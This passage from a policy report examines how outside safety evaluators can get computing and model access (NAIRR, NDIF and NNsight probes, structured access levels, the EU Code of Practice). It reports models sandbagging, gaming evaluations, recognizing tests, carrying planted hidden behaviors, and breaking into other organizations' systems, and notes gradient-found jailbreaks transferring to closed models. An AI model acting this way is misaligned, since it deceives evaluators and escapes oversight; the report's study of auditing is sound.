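| Questions or agent tasks on an open-weight model | Computers to run the model and its tools | Staff |
| Further training of an open-weight model, to see whether its safeguards come off | Computers | Staff and safe storage for the result |
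| Agent tasks on the public version of a closed model | API credits, if the developer has donated them for this subject | Staff, and money to test other developers' models |
| Uplift study with human participants | Computers or API credits | Participants, experts and ethical approval |
| Tests of a closed model without its filters | Nothing | The developer's agreement |
| Study of a closed model's internals | Nothing | The developer's agreement |

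NAIRR is most useful for research on open-weight models. Universities that can't afford the hardware to run the largest ones can get computing time through NAIRR. NSF separately supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a free service for experiments on the internals of these models.

More computing doesn't help the team run a closed model, because they don't have its weights. API credits give them only an ordinary customer's access and don't guarantee that the model will stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model's weights without notice while keeping its name.

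Donated credits also give the companies being tested some influence over who tests them. Each company decides how much to give and for which subjects, as Anthropic did with its climate offer. Kapoor and colleagues used credits from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models they ranked. That doesn't discredit their results, but public money could remove the companies' influence. NSF could buy credits at the normal price and let reviewers decide who gets them. Matching OpenAI's pledge would cost $1 million, enough for half a million runs at $2 each.

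Evaluators would then depend on the government instead. Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that publicly funded computing needs safeguards to keep researchers independent of government too. Her concern is reasonable, because from April 2025 NSF canceled many existing grants after a political review, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive. A team that expects to publish findings unwelcome to the administration has reason to want a second source of computing.

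### The bill to make NAIRR permanent

The operations center's award lasts five years. H.R. 2385, the CREATE AI Act, would put NAIRR itself into law. An earlier version cleared committees in both chambers in 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but Congress never passed it. The House Science Committee approved the current version 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, warned that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). As of September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed no later action. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

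The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would require NSF's director to establish NAIRR if the director judges the pilot a success. NAIRR would have a free tier and could charge for additional use. The amendment specifies no budget, so the size of the free tier would depend on what Congress provides each year. It also has no provision to protect users from political interference.

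For safety evaluators, the bill's most important clause concerns models. NAIRR could offer them, but NSF would only have to "seek to partner" with companies that might contribute them. A lab could still decline, or donate access on its own terms. Passing the bill would make the computing more secure but would not change access to closed models.

### Britain and Europe

The UK's AI Research Resource relies more on machines built with public money. It began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which British researchers can apply to use for free. AISI has priority access, so government testers and outside academics use the same machines. That makes it easier for them to share methods, though academics may have to wait when AISI is busy.

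The European Union's AI Factories are centers built around public supercomputers, with staff who help users develop and train models. The EU had chosen 19 sites by late 2025. Researchers can use them, but the program's main aim is to help European startups and small companies compete, so safety evaluators are not its typical users.

Both programs can give a small team enough computing for serious work on open-weight models. Neither obliges a developer to supply a closed one.

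### Research data centers as a precedent

Governments already let outside researchers study confidential material that they aren't allowed to remove. NAIRR Secure, one part of NAIRR, explores how to do this for AI research. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead it, and NSF describes its purpose as privacy-preserving research on controlled-access data. The contributions so far are mostly medical, such as clinical datasets and software that links patients' records without exposing their identities. Its stated purpose does not include protecting the weights of a company's model.

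The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are older and more developed. The Census Bureau runs them with other agencies and the institutions that host them, such as universities. An economist who wants to study the records of individual firms first submits a proposal to the agencies that own the data. If they approve it, the economist passes a background check and swears to keep the data confidential for life, with a penalty of up to five years in prison for breaking the oath. The economist then works in a secure room, or in some cases over an approved remote connection, while the records stay on the government's computers. Before any result leaves, officials check that nobody could use it to identify a person or a firm.

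Some of this would work well for closed models. A public body could vet evaluators once, on published criteria, so that a small university team would not have to win over each lab separately. Criminal penalties would reassure developers more than a private contract with a university does. Officials could also check evaluators' results for confidential information, as they do for economists. Unlike those officials, a lab would have a stake in whether the findings embarrassed it, and could use confidentiality as a reason to delay bad news.

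The largest difference is who holds the confidential data. The law requires firms to answer many Census surveys, so the government already has the records and can decide who sees them. No comparable US law requires labs to deposit their model weights, so a research data center for models would have none unless labs volunteered them or Congress compelled labs to provide them.

Checking what researchers take out would be harder as well. An economist usually leaves with a few tables, which officials check against settled rules, such as a minimum number of firms behind each figure. A safety evaluator might leave with thousands of transcripts, or with measurements of a model's activations, and nobody has equivalent rules for judging how much these reveal about the weights. Theft would also be more serious, because anyone who copied the weights would have the whole product. A building that held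 several labs' models would therefore attract the most capable spies.

Approval for a research project at a data center often takes months. Economists can wait because records from 2015 are still useful to them, but a frontier model may have a successor by the time an evaluator gets access. A center for models would therefore have to approve evaluators and their methods in advance, then give them access to each new model within days.

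The Census Bureau can be allowed to see the economist's work because nobody is testing the Bureau. A safety evaluator, however, has to hide its questions from the developer. Locked rooms and oaths don't solve that problem, so some researchers look to secure enclaves.

The precedent fits the evaluators' confidential material better than the labs'. Much like a confidential record, a set of hazardous biology questions is small, stays useful for years, and could belong outright to a public institution. Vetted teams could run the questions on open-weight models inside the facility without any lab's agreement. They would leave with only the scores, which officials could check as easily as an economist's tables. NAIRR already has the computers for this, and its NAIRR Secure group works on controlled access.

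## NDIF: public access to the internals of open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts open-weight models and provides software for studying their internals, free to researchers. A team that gets computing time through NAIRR still has to load the model and write that software itself. Northeastern University runs NDIF with a $9 million grant from NSF.

### Why look inside a model

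A model may give the biology team a useless answer because it lacks the knowledge, because its safety training leads it to withhold information, or because it has recognized a test and is failing on purpose. The answer could look the same in all three cases.

But the model's activations may differ between honest and deliberately false answers, and researchers can look for the difference with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. To build a lie detector, they get the model to give both kinds of answer, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two apart. Then they test it on new answers.

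A probe finds only a correlation. A probe meant to detect lying might instead detect play-acting, and so miss a model that lies in earnest. To learn whether internal activity causes a behavior, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behavior changes. For example, they could suppress the activity associated with recognizing a test and check whether the model then behaves worse. An ordinary API allows neither probing nor this kind of intervention.

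### One experiment, step by step

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of changing a model's internal activity. The example uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three of the thousands of neurons in a middle layer to 10 makes the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth".

A researcher can write this on a laptop with NNsight, the team's free Python library. The central part is three lines long:

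```
with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

The first line starts a run of the model on the prompt and sends the work to NDIF. The second overwrites the three neurons at the last word of the prompt. The third marks the model's output as a value to send back.

NNsight downloads only a description of the model's layout to the laptop, with placeholders instead of the weights. It also records the indented lines instead of letting Python run them immediately. This record, called an intervention graph, describes the experiment so that another computer can run it later.

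The model is a graph, C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values it computes, A is the set of operations that compute them, and E is the set of arrows connecting values to operations. The researcher's change is a second, much smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). The graphs are joined by two kinds of arrow, getters and setters. Getters run from V to A′ and carry the model's values into the researcher's operations. Setters run from V′ to A and carry new values back into the model. In the example, a setter feeds the 10s into the layer's next operation, and a getter collects the output. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so a researcher can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same pass.

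NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. The server queues the request, joins the graph to a model it has already loaded, runs the two together, and returns only the values that the researcher marked. The largest models are split across many graphics processors (GPUs). For these models, each part receives the whole graph, and the server gathers any values split across GPUs before it changes them.

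Besides overwriting neurons, researchers can, for example, compute gradients, which measure how a small change in an internal value would affect the output, or train a probe on the server and download only the finished probe. According to the NNsight guide, newer versions depart from the paper's design by extracting the researcher's code and running it in a separate thread, but researchers still write experiments in much the same way.

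### Many users, one loaded model

On an ordinary supercomputer, each researcher reserves GPUs and loads a separate copy of the model. NDIF loads one copy, which users take turns using. An intervention lasts for a single request and does not change the stored weights, so the next user gets the original model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the savings with activation patching, a standard way to find where a model handles a piece of information. The researcher copies activations from one prompt's run into another's. Llama normally completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris", but it answers "Rome" if the researcher copies in one layer's activations from the same sentence about the Colosseum.

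Loading the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 43.6 seconds on a dedicated machine. Setup on NDIF took 0.7 seconds because the model was already in memory. Patching was slightly slower on NDIF, at 2.4 seconds compared with 2.0, because the request and results had to cross a network. At those speeds, a dedicated machine would take less total time after about 114 runs in one session, so NDIF's saving in hardware matters more than its saving in time.

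Sharing a model also makes users wait longer. In a load test with up to 100 simulated users of the 8-billion-parameter model, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The server processed requests one at a time, but the team planned to combine several in a single pass, which should shorten the queue.

One reason for using a graph was to let users share a model safely. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon also lets researchers examine large models remotely, but it runs whatever code they write, so each user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. If NDIF now runs users' code too, it presumably needs other ways to keep users from interfering with each other.

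### The gap in research practice

The case for a public service rests partly on a survey in the same paper. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues collected 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models and noted the largest model each one studied. They compared these models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%, although much better open models were available. In 2019–2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 the ratio had risen to 10.3.

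The survey doesn't prove that hardware is the cause. Its papers all come from the citations of one review article, and the researchers had to estimate some exam scores from model size. Some scientists may prefer small models because they are easier to understand. But hardware must be part of the explanation, since loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of GPU memory.

### Machines, models and users

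NDIF runs on part of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40s each, 32 GPUs in total. NDIF offers Llama 3.1 in three sizes, up to 405 billion weights, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion. Users can also request other open models.

The facility is small for a national service. Its eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. The largest Llama takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and DeepSeek R1 about 670 at one byte, so the machine can't hold both at once. NDIF labels the two smaller Llama models "hot" and these two "warm", which probably means users have to wait while the server loads the warm ones. If so, users lose most of the time saved by preloading when they work with the models that universities are least able to run.

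The models are also old. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A researcher who wants to study the best open models of late 2026 would have to get NDIF to load one, if it fits on NDIF's hardware, or find another machine.

NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used the service or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members in its online community. The paper count includes work people did with NNsight on their own hardware and doesn't separate safety research from other research. As with NAIRR, this makes it hard to judge how much the service has contributed to safety evaluation.

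NDIF's *The Fabric* limits free computing to people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, though anyone can use the software. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European version that a German team built with that software. The team set up a server with eight GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences as part of a master's program, and chose 16 researchers from 29 applicants for a six-week pilot. Tutorials showed participants how to look for gender bias in a model's answers and for a "protective instinct" in its activations. The participants' own projects included activation patching and training probes, both useful in safety research.

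The pilot showed that a modest university can run such a service, though with technical problems. Use peaked in the last week, with more than 700 requests in one day. Models sometimes froze, and downloads of activation data were slow. A 70-billion-parameter model occupied five of the eight GPUs, and no other model could use the memory it left free.

Heithoff and colleagues also tried to move the system to another university's supercomputer. This was possible in principle, but they had to rebuild much of the setup. Supercomputers usually give each job a fixed time slot, whereas the system has to keep a model loaded and ready for requests. Public computing programs built around such machines can't easily replace NDIF, which is a good argument for funding it separately.

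Teams that already have large computers may prefer the tool described in *vLLM-Lens*, which reads and changes a model's activations. It is in the same UK government code repository as Inspect and works with it, so one test can score both what a model writes and what a probe detects. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing examples with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, in under four and a half minutes. On a single GPU, they found it 10.6 times faster than a version of NNsight, though they expected a forthcoming version of NNsight to be about as fast. They ran the comparison on the cluster they had tuned their own tool for, and did not test NDIF's remote service. The tool gives access to fewer parts of a model than NNsight, and users have to supply the GPUs.

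### Are open-weight models enough?

If academics can do their safety work on open-weight models, there is a good case for spending public money on services like NDIF, and access to closed models matters less. The survey found that most researchers were working well below the level of the best open models, so closed weights were not holding them back. An open model also stays the same, so another team can repeat an experiment years later, and no company can withdraw permission.

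Open models also need testing in their own right. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, NDIF's director, Bau (2024), points out that a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. Bau gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that people used to make child sexual abuse material.

The best open models already show some of the behavior that worries safety researchers. *vLLM-Lens* cites Read and colleagues (2026), who found that GLM-5, with about 750 billion weights, gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated. They did not find the same in smaller models, so a university that could run only small models would have missed both behaviors.

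But that result also supports the other side, because if some dangerous behavior appears only in the most capable models, the next kind may appear first in a closed one. Open models trail the frontier, so outside researchers could be unable to examine that behavior for months while the public is already using the model. The delay is even longer for researchers who depend on the models NDIF advertises.

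Findings may also fail to carry over from one model to another. The three neurons that turn "truth" into "lie" are numbers 394, 5490 and 8929 in one layer of one model, and the neurons with those numbers in any other model most likely do something unrelated. A team can't use a lie detector fitted to DeepSeek's activations on Claude. The method for building the detector might carry over, but even that could fail, because labs train their models differently and outsiders don't know the details.

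A team can partly check whether its recipe will work on a closed model by trying it on several open models from different developers. If it works on Llama, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, it has a fair chance of working on the closed model too. Only someone with access to the closed model's internals can confirm that it does.

Open-weight models therefore seem sufficient for most academic work on methods and for studying how a type of behavior arises. But studying them can't show whether a particular closed model is hiding something, which a safety evaluation often has to establish.

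### The same interface for closed models

NDIF's founders meant it to serve closed models as well as open ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of access to closed models a key limitation and encourage companies to adopt their approach. Because researchers send their experiments to the model without handling its weights, a lab could in principle offer the same interface to a closed model, which would be a form of structured access.

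Bau imagines a network of providers that all support NNsight. Some would be labs with their own safeguards against theft, and others would be neutral hosts that don't compete with the model's owner or its users. The NSF-funded service would be a pilot for later commercial or regulatory versions.

The main protection against theft would be a limit on downloads. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If the host capped total downloads across all users at 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take 200 days and use up everyone's allowance, which a watchful host would notice. Bau argues that researchers could still do the full range of legitimate work, because they can analyze data on the server and download only the results. That may be optimistic. Slow downloads of activation data were one of the main problems in the European pilot, and a strict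 limit would rule out some of what those users were doing.

As far as NDIF's own descriptions show, no frontier lab has offered this kind of access to a closed model. NDIF still contrasts its service with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which it calls black boxes. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* does offer an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, but OpenAI had already published its weights. Garçon shows that at least one lab can give its own staff remote access to the internals of large models. Labs are therefore more likely to be held back by unwillingness than by basic engineering, although they would need stronger security to open such a tool to outsiders.

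## Structured access to closed models

A lab that opened a closed model to outside researchers would have to decide what those researchers could do with it. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to keep security risks low by identifying the least access researchers need to do useful work.

### Five kinds of access

Bucknall and Trager sort access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying and a category they call "meta".

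Sampling means sending prompts automatically and collecting the outputs. It may include seeing the probabilities of possible next tokens and choosing how the model picks among them. Fine-tuning can be as simple as training the model on the researcher's own examples. A more flexible version lets researchers write their own loss function, the formula that measures error during training. Inspecting means reading internal values such as weights, activations and gradients. Modifying means changing them, as in the NDIF example that turned "truth" into "lie". The meta category covers background such as training data, how the developer trained the model, and families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

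A lab can let researchers modify a model in some ways without letting them inspect its internals. For example, a researcher can switch off part of the model and see how its answers change without learning the values in that part.

Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers to find out which kinds of model access researchers use. Thirty came from five AI organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 36 cited those papers. Twenty-six of the 37 papers by private firms studied only models built by the researchers' own organization. Only one of the 18 academic papers did so, while ten used open models and five used an API. A third of the 15 evaluation papers relied on an API alone, but none of the papers on alignment or interpretability (the study of how models work inside) did.

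Interviews are a useful supplement to a review of published papers, which misses projects that researchers abandoned for lack of access. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that access often decides which projects they pursue. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models they were studying. For instance, one published analysis attributed a model's odd behavior to training on human feedback, but its author later learned that the model had never had that training.

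The access researchers needed differed a lot by field. Evaluators could do much of their work by sampling, though some also wanted fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities. Alignment researchers depended on fine-tuning, which almost 75% of their papers used. Robustness researchers, who study how well a model withstands attacks and unfamiliar inputs, also wanted output probabilities and gradients. Interpretability researchers needed the most access, and one said, "You'd need everything."

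### The research API

Bucknall and Trager recommend that labs build a "research API" with more features than the commercial one. Researchers could see output probabilities, choose the sampling method and fine-tune the model. They would know which model they were using and something about its training. The API would also offer families of related models and keep old versions available after newer ones came out.

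They left out inspecting and modifying because model internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. That was reasonable in 2023, when interviewees thought interpretability couldn't yet handle the largest models. The omission is harder to defend now that researchers have run lie-detection probes on an open model with a trillion parameters.

Labs would give more sensitive access to researchers they had more reason to trust, and a board independent of the lab's own research could decide case by case. Bucknall and Trager also suggest an independent organization to stand between developers and researchers. A public body could do this job, which makes it the part of the proposal closest to shared public infrastructure. Bucknall and Trager warn that such an organization could itself concentrate power in the leading labs or make it harder for newcomers to enter the field.

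### When outputs are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving outsiders much deeper access than black-box testing, in which they can only send prompts and read the answers. Black-box testers can show that a model is able to give a dangerous answer by getting one, but they can't prove that it is unable to, because they can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. They also can't rely on a model's explanation of its own answer, which often doesn't match how the model arrived at it.

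White-box access lets evaluators search for failures more effectively. They can use gradients to find prompt changes that push the model toward a failure, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. They can also alter the model's activations directly. If the model still behaves safely, they have more reason to expect it to withstand ordinary prompts.

A model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that it does not do something. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a probe can't predict from the model's activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than many neutral answers, although the probe may be too weak to detect the information.

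"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also argues for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Evaluators who know what the developer has already tested can spend their time on other tests.

Others see more value in testing outputs. Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Google had an obvious interest in that conclusion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and pointing out that black-box tests work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves in practice.

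Two later experiments help settle which evaluations need more than black-box access. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent various tools and asked it to find hidden behaviors, such as flattery, that researchers had planted in models. The most successful were black-box tools that used a helper model to write many varied prompts. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models and made little difference in another. So an evaluator looking for a hidden behavior may do better with good prompting than with access to activations.

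*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied a harder case, in which models deliberately underperformed. The models could do this without leaving signs in their answers or written reasoning, so black-box detection was unreliable. Fine-tuning worked best because it tended to restore the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved honest models by a similar amount, which made them hard to distinguish from the sandbagging models.

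"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper et al.) is right about one important kind of evaluation, but its title doesn't apply to every kind. A team needs only outputs to show that a model can do something dangerous, or that the public product's safeguards fail. An uplift study with human participants also needs only outputs, though preferably from a version without safeguards. A team needs more than outputs to report that a model lacks an ability or isn't hiding one. Among the additional kinds of access, fine-tuning has the best evidence behind it so far, and a lab can offer it through an API without revealing the model's internals.

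Black-box testers can also borrow some white-box methods. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to find prompts that broke an open model, then trying those prompts on the closed ones. This is another reason to fund services like NDIF, but the method works only if the open and closed models share the weakness.

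### Three levels of access

The term "deeper access" is too vague to use in a contract or regulation. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about it and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Sample it before release, with filters on or off; use a helpful-only version; read its written reasoning | System prompt, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
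| Level 2 | Fine-tune it without restrictions on the examples, see output probabilities, change the sampling method, see how the filters respond | How the developer ran its internal tests, and the settings and tools the product uses | At least 20 business days |
| Level 3 | Read and change activations, use gradients, fine-tune with their own loss function, examine the filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

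Even Level 1 offers more time than some outside evaluators have had, such as those given one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Writing in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought labs could already offer Level 2 without serious security risks. At that time, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model.

They suggest Level 1 for minor updates, Level 2 for large jumps in ability, and Level 3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. But a developer would have to judge how capable its model is before deciding how thoroughly outsiders may check it. A lab that underestimated its model would also give evaluators less chance to find the mistake.

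### One dangerous ability at each level

Suppose the biology team wants to know whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed, a skill that someone trying to make a pathogen would need. The team has 100 secret questions, on which human specialists average 50%. The public product refuses to answer nearly all of them. The scores below are invented to show what the team could conclude.

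With Level 1 access, the team switches off the filters and uses the helpful-only version, which scores 30%, give or take 9 points. The team now knows that the model has some of the skill and that the safeguards are the public's main protection. It can turn off the filters and the refusal training separately to see which lowers the score more. It can also read the model's reasoning on the questions it got wrong, to see whether the reasoning was confused or stopped short of an answer. The 30% is a lower bound on the model's skill, because better prompts might raise the score and the model might be holding back.

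With Level 2 access, the team fine-tunes the model on several hundred other troubleshooting questions. If the score stays near 30%, the team can be more confident that the model lacks the skill. If it rises to 55%, anyone who stole the model and fine-tuned it the same way would have specialist-level help. The team still couldn't tell whether the training had uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one, a problem the sandbagging study also found. The team could run the same training on an open-weight model that also began at 30%. If that model gained only 5 points, the closed model's 25-point gain would look suspicious, though the two models might learn at different speeds.

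Output probabilities help with rare answers. The probability that a model will write a particular answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If the calculated probability of an answer is 0.001, a team that took 100 samples would have only about a 10% chance of seeing that answer even once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). The calculation requires an interface that scores text the team supplies, and one that shows only the few most likely tokens may not be enough. The calculation also covers only one wording of an answer, and a correct answer to a biology question may have thousands, so it works best for multiple-choice questions.

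Level 3 access could settle whether the model is holding back. The team trains a probe to find activity associated with recognizing a test, then suppresses that activity and asks the 100 questions again. If the score rises from 30% to 55%, the model must already have had the skill, because suppressing activity doesn't teach it any biology. The developer's records could also make a low score easier to believe, if they showed that the training data contained almost nothing on the subject and that internal tests also found about 30%.

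Even if every Level 3 test gave a result of 30%, the team couldn't completely rule out the ability, because a probe can fail to detect it. But the team could fairly report that it had found no sign of specialist-level skill using the best known methods, which a team with Level 1 access couldn't responsibly say.

### Who gets which access

The levels describe what a lab could offer but not who should receive it. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) treats model access as a policy problem in its own right. A lab has to decide which parts of a model to share, what people may do with them, and which groups get access, including its own staff, government institutes, outside evaluators, academics and the public.

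Labs can do harm by giving too much access or too little. They can't recall weights once they publish them, but being too strict may delay safety research while models are still fairly low-risk, and may leave control of the technology with very few people. Kembery and colleagues complain that these decisions rest mostly on theory, because few people have measured how much each kind of access helps researchers or criminals. They want evaluators to test the same model under several kinds of access, and governments to consider rules if companies' incentives prove too weak.

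*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) says that labs decide who gets access to their models case by case and with little explanation. It proposes that each lab publish a "Responsible Access Policy" committing it in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access. This would most help small, little-known university teams, which are less able than METR to negotiate with labs directly and need written rules to apply under.

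### What the EU code promises

The European Union has the most detailed rules on this so far. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The code's safety and security chapter, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to the most advanced models and has separate terms for testing before and after release.

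Before release, a signatory must have independent outside evaluators test the model, in addition to its own tests. It must give them adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and a version with the fewest safeguards. It must also provide information, time, computing and engineering support, which would cover much of a small team's budget. A signatory can skip outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days is one acceptable way to search.

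After release, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish the criteria it uses to judge applications. It may not train on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. The signatory can delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the danger. These terms are close to the safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

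The code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate or when access to activations is appropriate. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their three levels, but the code doesn't endorse that reading. "Best practice" means what the providers of advanced models accept as best, so if no lab gives outsiders white-box access, each lab can argue that best practice doesn't include it.

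### Whether a university team qualifies

The code does not exclude academics or small organizations. To test models before release, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential material. They can demonstrate expertise with a doctorate, a well-known evaluation method or three years of relevant work. The biology team could probably meet that standard. Security may be harder, since a university department rarely protects its computers as well as a specialist evaluator does. A shared public facility could provide that security for many teams.

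Evaluators also can't depend financially on the signatory. A laboratory that gets much of its funding from OpenAI would have trouble qualifying to test OpenAI's models, though free access for the test presumably doesn't count as financial dependence.

Qualifying doesn't entitle a team to access. The signatory writes the criteria and picks from the applicants, so it can choose a few evaluators it already knows and treat them as an adequate number. The terms for testing after release are more promising for academics because they require free access and published criteria, but they don't mention fine-tuning or activations. A successful applicant could rely on getting the sampling part of Level 1, but not the tools that best reveal a hidden ability.

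### Enforcement in 2026

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026. According to the Commission, the Office can request information or access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted or recalled. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if those discussions fail.

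The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Companies with the most advanced models got extra questions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman reminded reporters that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

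In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

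These steps put pressure on labs to explain their outside testing but don't order them to grant access. For small teams, the office's most useful power may be the one Lawfare describes to commission independent evaluations, including access to source code. A university team appointed by the office wouldn't have to persuade the lab first, but the office would probably favor evaluators with a record of testing frontier models.

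### How much of the research API exists

Charnock and colleagues' survey shows that by January 2026 labs had offered many parts of the research API at one time or another. OpenAI had let users fine-tune models on their own examples and see output probabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all let users adjust sampling. Some of these examples date from 2023, so although labs can provide these features, current models may not all have them.

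Fine-tuning access needs a further change before evaluators can use it to test for dangerous abilities. A sensible commercial service would screen out hazardous training examples, but the biology team needs those examples to run its test. The lab would have to lift this screening for evaluators it approves.

Labs had done less about information and stability. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier lab that had disclosed more about its training data than Level 1 requires. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model without changing its name, which suggests that researchers still can't count on old versions staying available. Commercial APIs offer models in several sizes, but labs give the helpful-only version, the most valuable member of a model family for a safety evaluator, only to evaluators they select.

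Government institutes have received more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with details of how the safeguards work and where they had failed before. Since October 2026, embedded evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic have had even deeper access. Both arrangements show that labs can share sensitive access with people they trust, but neither gives university teams an interface they can apply to use, as the research API was meant to.

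## Security risks of giving outsiders deeper access

Labs give sensitive access only to people they trust because any outsider they admit could leak, steal or damage the model. This is their strongest reason for restricting access. The most detailed account of it is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which presents the work of the Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce, run by the British defense institute RUSI. The paper lists what can go wrong, rates how much each kind of access contributes, and recommends controls.

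*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations with experts. The 39 people consulted included staff of frontier labs, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. Google supported the project and has an interest in the subject because it decides who may test its own closed models. But those who took part or commented also included people who want more outside testing, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Rumman Chowdhury. The paper does not argue for keeping evaluators out, and the first recommendation in RUSI's summary of it is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation".

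The taskforce considered only closed models, and only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators.

### Seven risks

Model theft means getting a working copy of a model, either by taking its weights or by distillation. In distillation, the thief sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about a model's training methods and data to build a similar one.

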